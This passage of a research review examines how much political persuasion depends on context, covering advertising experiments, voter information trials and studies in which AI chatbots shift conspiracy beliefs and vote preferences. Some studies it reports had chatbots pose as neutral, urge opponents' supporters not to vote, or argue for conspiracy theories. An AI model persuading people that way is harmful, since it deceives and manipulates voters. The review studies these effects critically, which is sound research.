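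## Studies that find small effects in every setting

Most of the comparisons so far are between studies that differ in their messages, years and methods as well as in the kind of question. A better test keeps the method the same and changes the setting. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) did this for presidential advertising in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, and found small effects in almost every setting they tested. They suspect that researchers have exaggerated how much persuasion depends on circumstances, partly because finding a difference helps an academic career more than finding a similarity.

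### Fifty-nine tests of presidential advertisements

In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, the researchers ran the same survey experiment on a new sample of Americans, about 34,000 people in all. Each week they picked prominent campaign advertisements and randomly assigned people to watch either one or two of them or a car insurance advertisement. This gave them 59 tests of 49 campaign advertisements.

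The average advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.05 points on a 1-to-5 scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

Only four of the 59 tests found effects clearly different from zero, and chance alone should produce about three. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published just those four, theorists could have invented reasons why one advertisement worked in October and another backfired in May.

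Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts on average. However, Democrats responded detectably only to pro-Democratic advertisements, while Republicans responded about equally to advertisements for either party. Average responses were also similar inside and outside the battleground states, where campaigns advertise most heavily. If earlier advertising had already persuaded most of the people it could, the effects should have been smaller in those states.

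The evidence on vote choice is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The average effect was 0.7 points, but the best estimate is that true effects varied between advertisements with a standard deviation of 2 points. If so, some advertisements would gain 4 points and others would lose 3. But the estimate is so uncertain that the data are also consistent with no variation. In one analysis, the effect on votes shrank by about 0.9 points a month as the election approached, as Kalla and Broockman would expect. Yet when the researchers showed the same advertisement in different weeks, it worked about equally well each time.

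The experiments also covered the primaries, when voters had less information and weaker party cues. Advertisements changed ratings of the candidates slightly less then than in the general election. The party-label theory predicts the opposite, but the difference could be due to chance. This is also a weak test of the theory because the samples included people from both parties, so a Republican might be rating Bernie Sanders, whose party she already knew. The vote question was about the November election, so the results do not show whether advertising can sway a Democrat choosing between two Democrats.

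Every advertisement was about a presidential candidate, and thirty of them attacked Donald Trump. The experiments are good evidence that such advertisements had no large effect in any part of the presidential race, but they don't test whether the same kind of advertisement would have a larger effect for an unknown candidate.

### The archive of campaigns' own tests

Campaigns have run similar experiments for other offices but usually keep the results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers all the tests of candidate videos that campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements in online surveys. The archive contains 146 experiments with 617 advertisements, all favouring Democrats, and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the researchers had the complete archive, campaigns could not withhold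 unfavourable results.

Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate and how favourably they saw the candidates. The researchers put both answers on scales from 0 to 100, with these average effects:

| Races | Effect on vote choice (95% interval) | Effect on favourability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Down-ballot, 2018 | 2.27 (1.60 to 2.94) | 2.62 (2.10 to 3.14) |
| Down-ballot, 2020 | 1.18 (0.86 to 1.51) | 1.42 (1.07 to 1.77) |
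| Presidential, 2020 | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.12) |

The presidential estimate for vote choice is close to the 0.7-point estimate from 2016 and much more precise. The effects of different presidential advertisements varied by only about 0.3 points around the new estimate, which supports the view that they all have roughly the same small effect.

The order of the rows fits the down-ballot pattern, but the fairest comparison is between down-ballot and presidential races in 2020, where the gap in vote choice is only 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.2. The gap in favourability is a little larger and harder to attribute to chance. The two down-ballot rows differ from each other by 1.1 points, over three times the 2020 gap in vote choice.

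One possible reason is that the 2018 races were mostly obscure, as the study's *Online Appendix* (2024) says. But the 2018 data are also weaker. Respondents could skip questions or say they had no opinion, and those who had not seen a campaign advertisement did so more often, probably because they had never heard of the candidates. As a result, the people who answered in the two groups were not quite alike, though correcting for the differences the researchers could measure barely changed the estimates.

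Some results within the down-ballot races contradict the idea that obscurity makes persuasion easier. In 2020, advertisements for state legislative candidates, who are among the least familiar to voters, moved vote choice 1.8 points less than advertisements in the baseline group of races (standard error 0.5), leaving an effect of about zero. In 2018, advertisements in races for governor improved favourability by about 2 points more than the baseline, though voters tend to know more about governors than about most other down-ballot candidates.

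One result does favour an explanation based on missing information, under which facts about a candidate should matter most where voters know least. In down-ballot races, advertisements containing such facts raised favourability more than other advertisements did, by 2.0 points in 2018 and 1.3 points in 2020. In the presidential race they did no better. But Hewitt and colleagues examined about thirty features, most of them with inconsistent results, and advertisements with more facts may have differed in other ways.

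Estimates of television advertising's effects by office imply that an advertisement has about twice as large an effect in a Senate race as in a presidential one, and nearly five times as large in a House race. In the archive's 2020 surveys, the down-ballot effect was about 1.4 times the presidential one, though allowing for chance, it could be anywhere from the same size to twice as large. The ratio should be larger in the surveys, because every respondent sees the advertisement, however obscure the race. Perhaps it is smaller because many of the 2020 tests came from fiercely contested Senate races, where the candidates were already well known. The archive has no race closely comparable to one for treasurer.

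All these effects would be far smaller outside a survey. According to a very rough estimate in the appendix, watching an advertisement in a survey changes stated voting intentions 100 times as much as one television viewing changes actual votes. The archive therefore gives some support to the idea that advertisements have larger effects in down-ballot races, but very little to the idea that they become powerful when the office is minor.

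### When opposing groups move the same way

Advertisements contain little argument, but Coppock makes a broader claim about arguments and evidence in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023). He reanalyses survey experiments on many policy questions and concludes that people who disagree usually move in the same direction, by similar small amounts, when they get the same information. Citizens can therefore be persuadable and still be polarised. The newspaper opinion articles described earlier, for example, left Democrats and Republicans about as far apart as before.

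Coppock's claim is about information. He accepts that learning which group supports a policy can push people in opposite directions. This raises the question of what happens when someone hears a good argument for a policy and also learns that her own party's leader opposes it.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether messages persuade people less when their party's leader disagrees. They showed Americans some of 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 current policy issues, and varied whether participants learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. Learning the leader's position changed people's opinions, but the messages persuaded them about as much whether or not they learned it. Rand writes that people treated the argument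 and the leader's position as separate pieces of evidence and combined them.

Suppose an argument raises a Republican's support for a policy by 4 points, and learning that Trump opposes the policy lowers her support by 6. If the two effects add together, she ends 2 points below where she started. Without the argument she would have ended 6 points down, so it did affect her, though an observer might think she had ignored it. If party loyalty had made her ignore the argument, she would have ended 6 points down with or without it.

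Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and found the results held up under several further checks. Their reproduction guards against errors in the original analysis, but they did not run a new experiment.

The result conflicts with the experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, in which people who read that the parties were far apart followed their own party even when the other side had the stronger argument. Tappin and colleagues covered 24 issues rather than two, so their result is less likely to depend on an unusual choice of issue. But they gave participants only the leader's position, whereas in real politics partisan media would also supply reasons for it and answers to the other side's argument. Telling people that the parties are polarised may also affect them differently from telling them what one politician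 thinks.

These findings count against strong versions of motivated reasoning and against the claim that persuasion stops working as soon as a party takes a side. A party may still win back people whom an argument has persuaded, but it does so by adding its own cue, not by cancelling the argument's effect.

Studies finding that the two parties move in parallel do little to weaken the Bayesian explanation for larger effects on unfamiliar questions. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both move 2 points on abortion after reading an argument, and both move 8 points on a rule about dialysis clinics. They have moved in parallel on both questions, yet opinion on the clinics moved four times as far. Parallel movement shows that the two parties respond alike to a given message, but how far they move can still depend on how much both already know about the subject.

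The evidence is mixed on whether independents, who might be expected to be less sure of their opinions, are easier to persuade than partisans. Independents responded no more than partisans to the 2016 advertisements, but Hewitt and colleagues found somewhat larger effects among independents in their archive. Party membership is a crude measure of certainty, because a lifelong Democrat may be very sure about Biden but know nothing about a candidate for attorney general.

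### Telling voters how their politicians have performed

A series of experiments in developing countries is harder to reconcile with the idea that people who know little are easy to persuade. Researchers gave voters basic facts they lacked about their politicians shortly before an election, and on average the voters did not change their votes.

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiments coordinated under a programme called Metaketa I. Separate teams planned seven trials with a common design and published the analysis plan before they began. Six went ahead, one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, and two in Uganda. Within two months of an election, the teams gave individual voters accurate, non-partisan information about the politicians in office, through leaflets, text messages or videos. The information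 covered politicians' work in the legislature in Benin, for example, and irregularities in a mayor's accounts in Brazil.

In most of the trials, researchers first asked voters how well they thought the politician had done. They could then separate voters who got good news, because the politician had done better than they thought, from those who got bad news. Otherwise the two reactions might have cancelled out.

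In a combined sample of about 24,000 people, good news raised support for the politician by an estimated 0.6 points (95 percent interval −2.0 to 3.2). Bad news also raised support, by an estimated 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5), rather than lowering it as expected.

The voters had plenty to learn, since across the trials their beliefs about their politicians had almost no relation to how those politicians had performed (the correlation was 0.05). The Bayesian model also predicts that voters react more to more surprising news, but Dunning and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the gap between what voters believed and what they learned.

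Weak reception is a better explanation. The top of the interval for good news is an average effect of 3.2 points. If only one voter in five took in the information, that would mean 16 points among those who did, about as far as Sam moved in the earlier example. If four in five took it in, it would mean no more than 4 points. But poor reception should have mattered less for a video than for a text message, and the estimates were close to zero in nearly every trial. The individual trials are too imprecise to settle the matter.

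The information may also have been new but given voters no reason to switch. A voter might not care how often her representative takes part in debates if he got her village a road. A voter who learns that the mayor's accounts are irregular still doesn't know whether the challenger would be more honest, and may doubt it. But a lack of relevance cannot easily explain every result. In the Burkina Faso trial, people received information about the quality of local public services, which probably matters to most of them, and bad news still had no detectable effect on votes.

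Paula Pickering, one of the researchers, concluded that such information needs to be salient, local and about particular politicians whose record the public does not know. The trials already came close to meeting these conditions. The information was about politicians on the voters' own ballots, compared them with other politicians, and often contradicted what voters believed. Voters may also need to care about the fact, which would fit both these trials and the Oregon Senate race. The Oregon campaign had picked out supporters of abortion rights, whereas the Metaketa teams sent voters facts without first finding out whether they cared about them.

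The trials could reliably detect a change of about 5 votes in 100, but they could easily have missed an effect as large as Kalla and Broockman's average for ballot measures. Still, they are strong evidence against the idea that ignorance alone makes voters easy to persuade with any message, delivered in any way.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

People who believe a conspiracy theory are the opposite case, because they are often very sure they are right. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the first prominent report that an AI chatbot could change such beliefs, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a short conversation, answering the evidence each person had given. A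 comparison group talked to it about something unrelated.

Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. It fell even among people who said the belief was important to how they saw the world. Someone who began 80 percent sure would typically have ended at 64 percent. The average believer therefore still leaned towards the theory, but the change was far larger than any advertisement in the Swayable archive produced.

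A person can hold a belief firmly without ever having heard a good answer to her reasons for it. Few people know enough about the melting point of steel to answer a friend who thinks the American government demolished the World Trade Center. The chatbot's replies were therefore probably new to most participants, although the theories were often decades old. On this reading, persuasion depends less on how firmly someone holds a belief than on whether the message contains something relevant that is new to her.

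Later experiments support the importance of facts. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the chatbot lost most of its influence when they told it not to use facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about as well whether or not participants were told this, and they also reduced poorly supported beliefs that did not involve a conspiracy. The same small group of researchers wrote all three papers, so replications by unconnected teams would be more reassuring.

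Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure whether it was true. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. A later conversation correcting the false claims undid the increase. The model was also much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

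## What experiments with AI chatbots show about different kinds of question

The conspiracy experiments showed that a chatbot can weaken a firmly held belief, but they did not compare familiar political questions with unfamiliar ones. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) came closer, testing chatbots that argued about three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinion moved least on the American presidential race and most on the ballot measure, which looks like the pattern we would expect from advertising and canvassing studies.

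In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one reviewer lists "larger effects on lower-salience topics" among the paper's major conclusions. The detailed results support that conclusion less well than the headline figures do.

### Four experiments with similar conversations

The first experiment took place in late August and early September 2024, about two months before the American election. The 2,306 participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, and half chose a personal quality such as integrity or competence. They wrote a few sentences about why that issue or quality mattered and how they thought the candidates differed.

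Lin and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that favoured Harris or one that favoured Trump, but told participants that the chatbot was neutral. The chatbot received the participant's preference and what she had written. They instructed it to be respectful and rely on facts, and it could search the internet. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, the participant marked her preference again.

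The Canadian and Polish experiments in 2025 followed almost the same procedure. In Canada the chatbots argued for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, the two leading candidates for president. All these conversations were about policy. Some participants talked to chatbots with extra restrictions, such as a ban on using facts.

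The Massachusetts experiment took place in the week before the November 2024 vote and had only 501 participants. They first marked their position on the measure from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). Those below 20 then talked either to a chatbot arguing for "yes" or to one arguing that cats are better than dogs. Those above 80 talked either to a chatbot arguing for "no" or to the one about cats. People in between talked to either a "yes" chatbot or a "no" chatbot.

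The table shows how far apart the two groups in each comparison ended up, after adjusting for where they started. The figures for Canada and Poland are for the standard chatbot, without the extra restrictions.

| Question and participants | Number of people | Comparison | Difference on the 0–100 scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, everyone | 2,306 | Two opposing chatbots | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
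| Canadian election, everyone | 766 | Two opposing chatbots | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish president, everyone | 523 | Two opposing chatbots | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Psychedelics, people who started from 20 to 80 | 193 | Two opposing chatbots | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | "Yes" chatbot and cats | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | "No" chatbot and cats | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

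The first four rows measure the gap between people whom the chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so each chatbot produced only about half of it. The Canadian results confirm this. The chatbot for Carney moved participants 4.6 points towards him from where they started, and the chatbot for Poilievre moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In Poland, each chatbot moved people 5.2 points.

By the same reasoning, each American chatbot moved people by only about 1.4 points. The gap between the two chatbots was 2 to 3 points, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives as the American effect and describes as larger than the average effect of political advertising. In the 2016 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, a single advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by about 1.2 points. The scales differ, since people chose between the candidates in the chatbot experiment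 and rated one candidate at a time in the advertising experiments. Still, an eight-minute conversation about a presidential candidate does not seem to have achieved much more than a short video. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in the peer review file that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American presidential race.

### Whether opinion on the ballot measure moved further

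Among people without an extreme position on psychedelics, each chatbot moved opinion by about 11 points. That was eight times as far as in the presidential race and more than twice as far as in Canada or Poland. The group had 193 people, and chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

But this comparison is between people with moderate views on one question and everybody on another. Someone who starts at 100 for Trump cannot move any closer to him. In the peer review file, Lin and colleagues write that a large fraction of the Americans started at 0 or 100. When these people talked to the chatbot for their own candidate, their change counted as zero in the average.

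The Massachusetts experiment avoided this problem by keeping strong supporters of the measure away from the "yes" chatbot and strong opponents away from the "no" chatbot. Everyone who talked about psychedelics therefore had room to move in the direction the chatbot was pushing. This design is sensible for studying whether opponents will change their minds, but it produces a higher average effect than the design of the other three experiments.

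Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who isn't already fully on its side 10 points toward it. If half the participants already support that side completely, the average shift will be 5 points. If the researchers use the same chatbot on the same question but include only people on the other side, the average shift will be 10.

A fairer comparison would look at people who started on the side the chatbot was arguing against. In Massachusetts, strong opponents moved by 15 points and strong supporters by 6, which averages about 9 if every person counts equally. In Canada and Poland, according to the peer review file, the chatbots changed the stated vote of about 10 in 100 people who had not supported the candidate the chatbots favored. The Massachusetts figure is a shift along a scale, while the other counts people who changed their answer. Still, these results don't suggest that an unfamiliar ballot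 measure was much easier to influence than a national election with well-known parties.

The ballot estimates are also imprecise. The figure for strong opponents comes from 99 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Strong opponents appear to have moved further than strong supporters, but the gap is only about twice its standard error. Massachusetts voters later rejected the measure, but the sample contained twice as many strong supporters as strong opponents, so the sample's average would not describe the state's voters.

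The chatbots' instructions differed as well. In Massachusetts, the chatbot's main goal was to change how participants would vote on the measure, and its secondary goal was to keep them engaged in the conversation. In the American presidential experiment, the chatbot was supposed to influence both whom people preferred and whether they voted. It tried to win over the other candidate's supporters and also to persuade them to stay at home. A voter might reasonably find it odd to be urged to support a candidate and not to vote. The Canadian and Polish chatbots did not try to keep anyone from voting, so this difference might also explain part of the gap between those countries and the United States.

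Lin and colleagues also asked the Massachusetts participants about related subjects. In the middle group, people who had talked to one chatbot and people who had talked to the other ended up 16 points apart on whether psychedelics should be legal and 9 points apart on legalising drugs in general. They were less than 3 points apart on cannabis, a gap that chance could explain. Massachusetts had legalised cannabis in 2016, so participants had probably settled their views on it. The small gap shows that participants did not simply become more favourable or more hostile to every kind of drug. It does not show that the chatbots would have failed to change views on cannabis, because they did not argue about it.

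### Why Americans moved least

Among similar experiments, Lin and colleagues found the largest gap between the American presidential race and the national elections in Canada and Poland. The difference between opposing chatbots' effects was more than three times as large in those two countries as in the United States. All three elections were prominent contests between candidates with party backing, so the results should have been similar if salience or party labels determined how far opinion could move.

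In the peer review file, Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots had less to add because Americans had already received a lot of information about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. This is the pretreatment explanation described earlier, and it fits the reasoning behind Broockman and Kalla's comparison of messages about Trump and Biden. But Lin and colleagues did not measure what participants already knew, and they present the explanation as a possibility for future research.

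The candidates' careers make the suggestion plausible. Trump had been president for four years and was running for the third time. Carney had run two central banks but had never held elected office before he became Liberal leader in March 2025, and Nawrocki was a historian running for office for the first time. Canadian and Polish voters could have known the parties well and still had much to learn about Carney and Nawrocki.

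Poilievre and Trzaskowski were more familiar than their opponents, Carney and Nawrocki. Poilievre had been in parliament for two decades, and Trzaskowski had narrowly lost the previous presidential election. The chatbots for Carney and Nawrocki did about as well as those for their rivals. They should have done better if only newcomers were easy to argue for. This is a weak test, though, because a chatbot for Poilievre could also tell participants new things about Carney, and participants rated the two men against each other on a single scale.

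Other differences between the experiments could matter. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities rather than policy. The gap between the opposing chatbots was about 3.8 points on policy and 1.9 on personality. Since 3.8 is still far below the 10 points in Canada, the choice of subject explains little of the difference between the two countries. The later experiments may also have used better models, and a reviewer asked whether people change their minds more easily in countries with several large parties than in a two-party system. Three countries are too few to separate these explanations.

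The restricted chatbots provide better evidence that information mattered. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap between opposing sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot for Nawrocki moved his own supporters about 3 points towards Trzaskowski. Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the individual barely changed the effect.

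If people learn facts from a chatbot, their views should shift more on questions where they know few facts already. The experiments with restricted chatbots do not test this, because Lin and colleagues did not compare well-informed voters with poorly informed ones. Besides facts, the instructions prohibited rationality, critical thinking and reason-based persuasion, a restriction one reviewer called "extremely lobotomizing". The lack of reasoning may therefore explain some of the lost influence.

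The chatbots persuaded politically involved people less than others, a pattern Lin and colleagues say they found consistently across their experiments. Such people have probably heard more of the arguments, which could explain the difference, but they may also care more about their side. The pattern also came from an unplanned, exploratory search through many characteristics. The chatbots still had a detectable effect on even the most involved people.

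Participants in the candidate experiments talked about whatever mattered most to them, and those who discussed policy mostly chose subjects that politicians argue about constantly. The large shifts in Canada and Poland therefore occurred on issues that people cared about and had presumably thought about before. Caring about an issue did not keep people's opinions from changing, as with trade in Lecheler's framing experiment. Lin and colleagues agree with a reviewer that the effects might have been larger if they had assigned topics at random, since participants might then have discussed issues they had weaker views on.

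### What remained a month later

Lin and colleagues contacted the participants in the American presidential experiment again, and about 84 percent responded, on average 41 days after the conversation. Vargiu and Nai report that roughly one-third of the effect remained, though the evidence for that figure is weaker than it sounds. They treat the result as an answer to the criticism that the first shifts were too volatile to matter.

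Lin and colleagues compared each person's answers from just before the conversation with their answers just after it and at the follow-up. For every point people had moved at first, they were still 0.34 points from their starting position at the follow-up (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.44). When the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original opinion, the figure fell to 0.25.

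People never mark a scale with perfect accuracy, so small random errors can make their answers shift even when their opinions don't. Someone whose real position stays at 60 might mark 57 before talking to the chatbot, 61 afterwards and 60 a month later. Her answers would show a 4-point shift, most of which lasted, although the chatbot hadn't changed her opinion.

If all the answers contain equal amounts of random error, and opinions vary much more than that between people, the best prediction of a third answer is close to the average of the first two. About half of the "change" would then appear to persist under the researchers' method, even though there was no change. Lin and colleagues found that their method worked in simulations, but their simulated participants reported both the original opinion and the immediate change without error.

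Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, because random errors should be about equal in both. The remaining difference in candidate preference was about 0.7 points, or 26 percent of the original, and Lin and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. They reasonably point out that a small remaining effect is hard to detect. One of several other measures did show a difference. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one (interval 0.4 to 5.5). The corresponding difference for Trump was almost exactly zero.

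The chatbots' effect on preferences in the presidential race may have partly lasted, or it may have disappeared. This matters because one reason to expect persuasion to work differently on new questions is that its effects may last longer. If other information about the candidates wears away the effect, it should fade faster among people who follow the campaign. Lin and colleagues asked participants how closely they had followed news about the candidates and found no clear sign that this affected how long the changes in preference lasted. But the follow-up covered only the presidential race, so it cannot show whether changes in opinion about psychedelics would have lasted longer than changes in opinion about Trump.

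### Seven hundred British issues

Comparing only four questions leaves doubts about what else differs between them, and a study of several hundred could do much better. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) collected suitable data for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, in which chatbots discussed 707 political issues with 42,357 people in Britain, who gave 76,977 responses. The researchers mainly wanted to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive, so they compared 19 models and different ways of training and instructing them.

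According to Vargiu and Nai's summary of the results, a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasiveness, and extra training for persuasion made models up to 50 percent more effective. A chatbot that combined all the best methods moved opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed with the position it argued for.

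These figures are much larger than those for the American presidential race, but the difference between the two papers is very little evidence that policy issues are easier to influence than candidates. The 16-point estimate is for a chatbot that the researchers had optimised to persuade, while Lin and colleagues used ordinary models. The participants also lived in another country and answered different questions.

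People who disagree have more room to move, so the 26-point figure does not show that disagreement makes people easier to persuade. If half of the participants began by disagreeing and the average for all participants was 16 points, the other half moved by about 6 points, since (26 + 6) ÷ 2 = 16. Many of them may already have been near the top of the scale.

The headline averages combine all 707 issues, so they don't show whether opinion moved less on familiar issues, on issues where people were more certain, or on issues where the parties were further apart. To find out, researchers would need to measure familiarity, certainty and the gap between the parties before the conversations, ideally in a separate group of people. They could then compare the effect at different levels of familiarity while holding certainty and the gap between the parties constant.

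If researchers divided the issues into a more familiar half and a less familiar half, each half would contain about 38,000 responses, which should be enough to detect even a difference of a point or two. Estimates for single issues would be very noisy, because each issue has an average of only about 109 responses, spread over many versions of the chatbot. Comparing the two halves would still not prove that familiarity caused any difference, because obscure issues may also matter less to people or have better arguments on one side.

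Such an analysis from a separate team would help. Scientific American notes that David Rand, who also worked on the conspiracy experiments, is a senior author on both the British study and the one by Lin and colleagues. He said the findings go against the prevailing view that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult. They do go against the strongest version of that view, but the average effect across many issues can be large even if opinions on some of them hardly change.

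The chatbots' accuracy may also vary with the subject. Vargiu and Nai report that the British models whose answers contained the most information were the most convincing and also made the most errors. A participant who has heard the minimum wage debate before might recognise a false claim about it, but she is less likely to catch one about the licensing of psychedelics. A chatbot could therefore have more influence on an obscure question partly because fewer people notice its mistakes. The average results for accuracy and persuasion do not show whether this happens.

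### Sorting questions by how strongly people feel

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) arranged short online debates in which participants faced either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. They grouped the topics into three levels by how strongly people tended to hold opinions on them, and assigned the topics at random. In some debates the opponent also received personal information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation.

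This design comes closer to testing the role of prior opinion than comparing an election with a ballot measure does, because the format, model and participants are similar for all three groups of topics. The study's best-known result, however, is about personalization. When GPT-4 had personal information about the participant, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in about 64 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive.

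Comparing GPT-4 with a human opponent can hide the effect of the topic. Suppose that on a topic where opinions are weak, GPT-4 moves people by 8 points and a human moves them by 6, while on a topic where opinions are strong, GPT-4 moves them by 3 points and a human by 1. GPT-4's advantage is 2 points in both cases, although people moved much further on the first topic. To learn whether weak opinions are easier to change, we would need the average shift for each group of topics, not the difference between the opponents.

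The sample is also small for this purpose. Of the 900 participants, only a few hundred debated GPT-4, and they were divided among three groups of topics and two versions of the chatbot. The study could easily have missed a fairly large difference between weak and strong opinions. The topics are also grouped by how people in general feel about them, but a participant may care intensely about a topic most people are indifferent to.

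For *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked American Democrats and Republicans about topics that most people would know almost nothing about. One was covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage and exists in only a few states. Participants could discuss each topic with a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or had no deliberate bias. Their opinions tended to move towards a biased chatbot's side, even when that side conflicted with their party's usual position.

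Obscure topics suited this experiment because participants had few existing opinions about them, so the researchers could see how a chatbot's bias shaped new ones. The results do not show that obscurity made participants easier to persuade, because every topic in this part of the study was obscure. In a second part, participants acted as a mayor and divided money between familiar public services such as schools, welfare and public safety. The biased chatbots influenced those decisions too, so their influence was not limited to unfamiliar subjects. We can't compare the sizes of the two effects, because dividing a budget is very different from rating an opinion.

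Several other studies have tested AI persuasion on familiar and divisive issues. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* tested written messages on a range of proposed policies, chosen to include polarised ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used controversial issues in American politics. They found that neither messages tailored to the individual nor conversations designed to make people think more deeply were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

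That last result is more consistent with the Polish experiment, where tailoring made no detectable difference, than with the debates with GPT-4. If a chatbot's advantage comes from supplying relevant facts, it should do best on questions where people have not yet heard them, whereas if it comes from knowing a person's values, it might do best on moral issues that people have long cared about. Lin and colleagues' results with restricted chatbots favour the explanation based on facts, but a proper test would vary both the tailoring and how familiar participants were with the question.

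### How the choice of questions affects the average

Any estimate of how much AI changes political opinion depends on which questions the researchers tested. They often have practical reasons to choose questions on which opinion can easily move. For example, if nearly everyone already agrees with a proposal, an experiment has little chance of showing that a chatbot can increase support for it.

Suppose there are 100 questions in a country's politics. A conversation with a chatbot moves opinion by 3 points on each of 80 familiar questions and by 12 points on each of 20 obscure ones. The average across all the questions is then:

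0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 points

An experiment will find an effect of 12 points if it tests only obscure questions, but 3 points if it tests only familiar ones, such as the minimum wage and immigration. Even if it is well run, neither experiment measures the average effect of AI on political opinion. Journalists who report the first result as a general finding will overstate AI's influence by a factor of two and a half.

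Even the average of 4.8 gives every question equal weight. A campaign trying to win a presidential election cares about the familiar questions that decide it, but a company that wants a favourable rule on an obscure product cares about only one of the 20 questions. For that company, the right figure would be 12 points, and the average would be misleadingly low.

Researchers can also inflate an average by using a trial run to choose their questions. Suppose the true effect is 5 points on each of 50 questions, and each estimate from a small trial has a standard error of 4 points. The ten highest estimates will average about 11 points, more than twice the true effect. If the researchers run a new experiment on those ten questions, the average should fall back to about 5. If they include the trial results in their final estimate, some of the exaggeration will remain.

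How participants are chosen can have the same effect. The Massachusetts experiment assigned people with strong opinions only to a chatbot that disagreed with them, and the 26-point figure from Britain covers only people who disagreed at the start. Both are useful for judging whether AI can win over opponents, but comparing them with averages for whole populations, such as the estimate for the American presidential race, does not isolate the effect of the subject.

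Everyone in these experiments agreed to talk to a chatbot and discussed whatever question the researchers assigned. Lin and colleagues write in the peer review file that campaigns would find it hard to get voters, particularly their opponents' supporters, to do the same. As with leaflets, this should be hardest on dull and obscure subjects, so the experiments could exaggerate how much chatbots would influence opinions on those subjects.

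But a voter who ignores every leaflet about dialysis clinics may still ask a chatbot to explain the measure when she fills out her ballot. She has less reason to ask about the presidential candidates, whom she already knows. If many people use chatbots this way, persuasion on obscure questions would no longer be held back by messages going unread. To find out, researchers would have to record which political questions people choose to ask about and measure how far the answers change their votes.

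## How settled public opinion about AI is

People can have firm views on one question about AI and almost none on another, even though the subject looks new enough that opinions should be easy to change. Chatbots have been in wide use for only a few years, and most laws about them are newer still. Yet in 2026 most Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while a third could not say which level of government should take the lead.

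### What people have heard and what they know

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of American adults. The first, in February and March 2026, surveyed about 1,300 people, and the second, in June and July, included 1,241 of them. By the second survey, 76 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, so the subject itself was not new to most respondents.

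Many Americans have worried about AI for years. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. Most of that rise had happened by June 2025, when the figure was 50 percent among Republicans and 51 percent among Democrats, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

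The table shows Annenberg's results on some more specific questions. The "not sure" column includes people who gave no answer.

| Question | Survey | Main answer | Not sure | Democrats giving main answer | Republicans giving main answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much has the government done to regulate AI? | June–July | Too little, 68% | 1% | 80% | 58% |
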